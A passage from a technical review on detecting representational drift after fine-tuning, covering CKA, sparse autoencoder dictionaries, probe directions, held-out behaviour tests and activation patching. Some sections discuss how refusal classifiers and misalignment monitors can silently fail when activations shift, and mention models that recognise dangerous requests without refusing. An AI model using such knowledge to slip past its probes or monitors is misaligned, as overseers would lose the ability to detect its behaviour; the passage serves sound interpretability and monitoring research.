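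That conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence. The layer-by-layer comparison used attention patterns, and the paper reports no correlation coefficient between CKA and importance. CKA at a late layer also includes everything that earlier layers changed, whereas the importance score covers only the layer's own connections. In addition, the method finds what the fine-tuned model needs for the task, which may be a component that pre-training built and fine-tuning didn't change. A weak correlation would therefore be unsurprising, even if every change that fine-tuning made was essential.

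Fine-tuning on one task usually damaged performance on a different kind of task, and the damage tended to increase with the number of important components the tasks shared. In a separate intervention, the researchers therefore froze the shared components, fine-tuned the rest of the model on the first task, and tested it on the second. Performance on the second task was better than after ordinary fine-tuning in all nine combinations they tried with Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2-0.5B, with relative gains of 2% to 84%.

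The freezing test is evidence that changes to the shared components cause some of the interference. But freezing any large part of a model limits how much fine-tuning can change it, and the researchers report no comparison with an equal number of randomly frozen components. They also selected components by importance instead of by drift, so the test can't show whether the late layers with the lowest CKA mattered. The curves and the freezing test give a good reason not to rely on CKA alone when choosing which layers to protect, but they don't show that a drop in CKA is harmless.

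### Sparse autoencoders after fine-tuning

Drift can matter even if the model behaves well, because researchers build tools that depend on the anchor's coordinates. A sparse autoencoder is one such tool. It approximates an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of features, many of which people can interpret:

$$f_i(x)=\max(0,\;w_i^\top x+b_i),\qquad x\approx b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i .$$

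The directions $w_i$ and $d_i$ are learned from the anchor's activations and stay fixed afterwards. If fine-tuning rotates the activations, as in the earlier example of two swapped features, the dictionary gives the wrong feature values even though CKA is still 1. Direct drift is therefore a better sign than CKA that a dictionary may have stopped working.

Tests in 2024 gave mixed results on whether a dictionary trained on a model still works after fine-tuning. A dictionary trained on Mistral-7B explained 68% of the variance in that model's activations and still explained 58% after fine-tuning on mathematics. One trained on Gemma-2B reconstructed the activations of a version fine-tuned for Python far less accurately than predicting the average activation would have. The mean cosine between the old and new activations was 0.96 for the Mistral pair and 0.67 for the Gemma pair, so measuring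 drift directly would have indicated that the Gemma dictionary might fail. The Gemma version had also gone through instruction tuning first, so the comparison doesn't isolate the difference between the two models.

More recent work suggests that problems usually arise in the deepest layers. *DLM-Scope* (2026) studied Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which generates text by filling in masked tokens. The researchers inserted two dictionaries into the instruction-tuned model, one trained on the base model and one on the tuned model. The two had nearly identical effects on the model's output at five layers from 1 to 23, but not at the deepest layer.

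Further training can also reduce a dictionary's reconstruction error without making its individual features as useful as before. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) followed two families of language models through successive generations, each trained on the output of the one before. The original dictionaries fitted each generation less well than the last. Further training of a dictionary removed most of the reconstruction error, but in one family, classifiers that used only its few most informative features still performed worse than before, while classifiers that used the whole dictionary did not. The information remained but was spread over more features, which makes individual features less useful for interpretation. In the other family, Gemma, retraining largely fixed this problem too. Each family had only one training run per generation, so ordinary variation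 between runs could explain some of the difference between families.

*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports both CKA and dictionary quality for models that match images with captions. Standard fine-tuning lowered CKA with the original model, and the original dictionary effectively collapsed. Adding a penalty on the distance between the old and new representations kept CKA at 1.0 and the dictionary's error low. Because the penalty restrains every kind of movement, including rotations, the result shows that limiting movement protects a dictionary, but not whether a high CKA would be enough.

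Some researchers use a fixed dictionary to measure the drift itself. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) passes a fine-tuned Gemma model's activations through dictionaries trained on the original model. Because the dictionaries are fixed, any change in their output must come from the model, but a feature that responded to legal text in the original may respond to something else after fine-tuning, so its old label needs checking against new examples. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tries to predict whether narrow fine-tuning is making a model misbehave more broadly. One of its baselines averages the activations over 115 neutral prompts at each checkpoint, encodes the average with a frozen 256-feature dictionary, and gives the change to a regression model. This baseline depends on the shift in average activations,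 which CKA removes by centring.

### A reasoning direction after reinforcement learning

A single direction is a simpler tool than a dictionary. A researcher computes it by subtracting the average activation on one kind of input from the average on another, then scores new inputs by their position along it. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, tested whether a direction that separates reasoning problems from factual questions still separates them after reinforcement learning.

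Nabi ran 200 mathematics problems and 200 factual questions of similar length through Qwen3-0.6B and a public version of it trained on school mathematics with GRPO. GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method that rates each answer against others to the same question. In both versions, a linear classifier separated the two groups almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. AUROC is the probability that a random example from one group scores higher than a random example from the other.

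The direction had moved considerably. The cosine between the old and new directions averaged 0.45 over the 28 layers and fell to 0.17 around layer 15. Directions taken from separately trained classifiers gave almost the same average. The activations changed too. The mean cosine between activations for matching inputs fell from 0.99 at the first layer to 0.49 at the last. Nabi concludes that training preserved the distinction but changed how the model encodes it.

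The experiment doesn't score the new model's activations with the old direction, which is the test a user of that direction would most want. A cosine of 0.45 between the old and new directions isn't enough to tell whether the old one still works. Suppose the two groups in the new model are 8 standard deviations apart along the new direction, with equal noise in every direction. They are then still 3.6 standard deviations apart along the old one, which gives an AUROC of 0.99. But if a monitor used a threshold midway between the groups, and training had shifted all the activations by 1.8 standard deviations along the old direction, half of one group would now fall on the wrong side of the threshold, even though the AUROC would be the same.

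It is also doubtful that the direction represents reasoning. A classifier that used only word frequencies reached an AUROC of 0.99 on the same examples, so vocabulary alone nearly separates the groups. Nabi acknowledges this and the limits of testing one small model and one trained version. The study didn't compute CKA scores, so it can't show whether each layer's representations rotated as a whole, which wouldn't affect CKA, or changed shape.

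### Behaviour tests on held-out examples

When a score crosses its alarm level, the most direct check is to test both checkpoints on questions that were not used in training or in choosing the checkpoint. Only this check can establish that behaviour has changed. It doesn't identify the cause, and it covers only the abilities the researcher thought to test.

Both checkpoints should answer the same questions, because counting the answers that flip is more precise than comparing two separate accuracies. If $b$ of $n$ answers go from right to wrong and $c$ go from wrong to right, accuracy changes by $(c-b)/n$, with a standard error of

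$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}\,.$$

If a model answers the same 500 questions before and after fine-tuning, and makes 30 new errors and gives 15 new correct answers, its accuracy falls by 3 points with a standard error of 1.3. If the two scores came from separate samples of 500 questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.5 points at 80% accuracy, and the same fall would look like noise.

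If the new checkpoint refuses all 300 dangerous requests in a test, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. It also helps to read a sample of the answers and record the loss on fixed reference answers. In Wu's experiment, for example, the representations drifted a lot and the loss on mathematics improved, but the model gave fewer correct answers, mostly because of formatting.

### Old and re-fitted classifiers

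Linear classifiers show whether a layer still contains a particular piece of information. The researcher first trains one on the anchor's activations, for example to detect whether a request is dangerous. They then apply it unchanged to the new checkpoint, apply it again with only its threshold adjusted, and finally train a new classifier on the new checkpoint's activations. They should measure accuracy at each step on examples that no classifier was trained on.

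| What works on the new checkpoint | What it indicates |
|---|---|
| The old classifier, unchanged | The old direction and threshold still separate these inputs |
| The old classifier with a new threshold | The activations have shifted along the old direction |
| Only a re-fitted classifier | The information remains, but the old tool needs replacing |
| None of them | The information is missing, no longer linear, or too faint for the sample |

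If a re-fitted classifier still works, the change in the score may be a false alarm, like the one Davari and colleagues produced by moving one class of images. But this doesn't establish that the model uses the information. A refusal classifier might still reach 99% on a model that no longer refuses, because the model may recognise dangerous requests without refusing them.

Two controls are worth running and take little effort. Training on shuffled labels should give chance accuracy, and if it doesn't, the evaluation has a leak. A classifier trained only on word counts shows how much of the result the vocabulary could explain. In Nabi's study, the word-count control changed the interpretation more than any other control.

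### Swapping activations between checkpoints

Swapping activations, or patching, is the check that can link a change at a particular layer to a change in behaviour. The researcher runs the same text through both checkpoints, replaces some of the fine-tuned model's activations with the anchor's, and lets the fine-tuned model finish the calculation. If $m$ is the behaviour of interest, such as the refusal rate, the share that the swap restores is

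$$R=\frac{m_{\text{patched}}-m_{\text{tuned}}}{m_{\text{anchor}}-m_{\text{tuned}}}.$$

If the anchor refuses 95% of dangerous requests, the fine-tuned model 60% and the patched model 88%, $R$ is 0.8. The reverse swap, which puts the fine-tuned model's activations into the anchor, tests whether the changed activations are enough to produce the new behaviour in the otherwise unchanged anchor.

The meaning of the result depends on what the researcher swaps. Replacing the whole residual stream after layer 12, at every token, swaps out the combined output of all the layers up to 12, so it can't isolate the effect of layer 12. Replacing only what layer 12 adds to the stream isolates it better, but that addition still depends on the layer's inputs. A more selective version subtracts only the average shift between the checkpoints. If that restores the behaviour, CKA could not have detected the change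 that mattered.

*SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) applies a related idea to dictionary features. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematical reasoning and found that only a small share of the features at layer 25 had shifted much. They then set the most-shifted features to zero, a few more at a time, and measured accuracy on mathematics problems. Zeroing tests whether the model depends on those features, but the model may depend on a feature without depending on its shift. Restoring the anchor's values would test the change more directly.

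*The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) combines these methods to compare a model's representations of the same question under different system prompts (standing instructions that precede the conversation). It uses CKA as the main measure, along with Procrustes analysis and cosine similarity, and uses activation patching to test whether the differences affect the output. The same design would work equally well for comparing checkpoints.

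Patching can disrupt a model simply because it creates a mixture of activations that neither model would produce by itself. A lower refusal rate means little if the swap also destroys the model's fluency. The test therefore works best on fixed text, before the two models' answers diverge, with the probability of the next token as the measure. It also needs a comparison swap of the same size at layers or components where the score showed no notable change. Li and colleagues found that replacing 400 randomly chosen signals removed about half of a model's performance, so a large effect from a single swap doesn't by itself show that the researcher has found the right layer or component.
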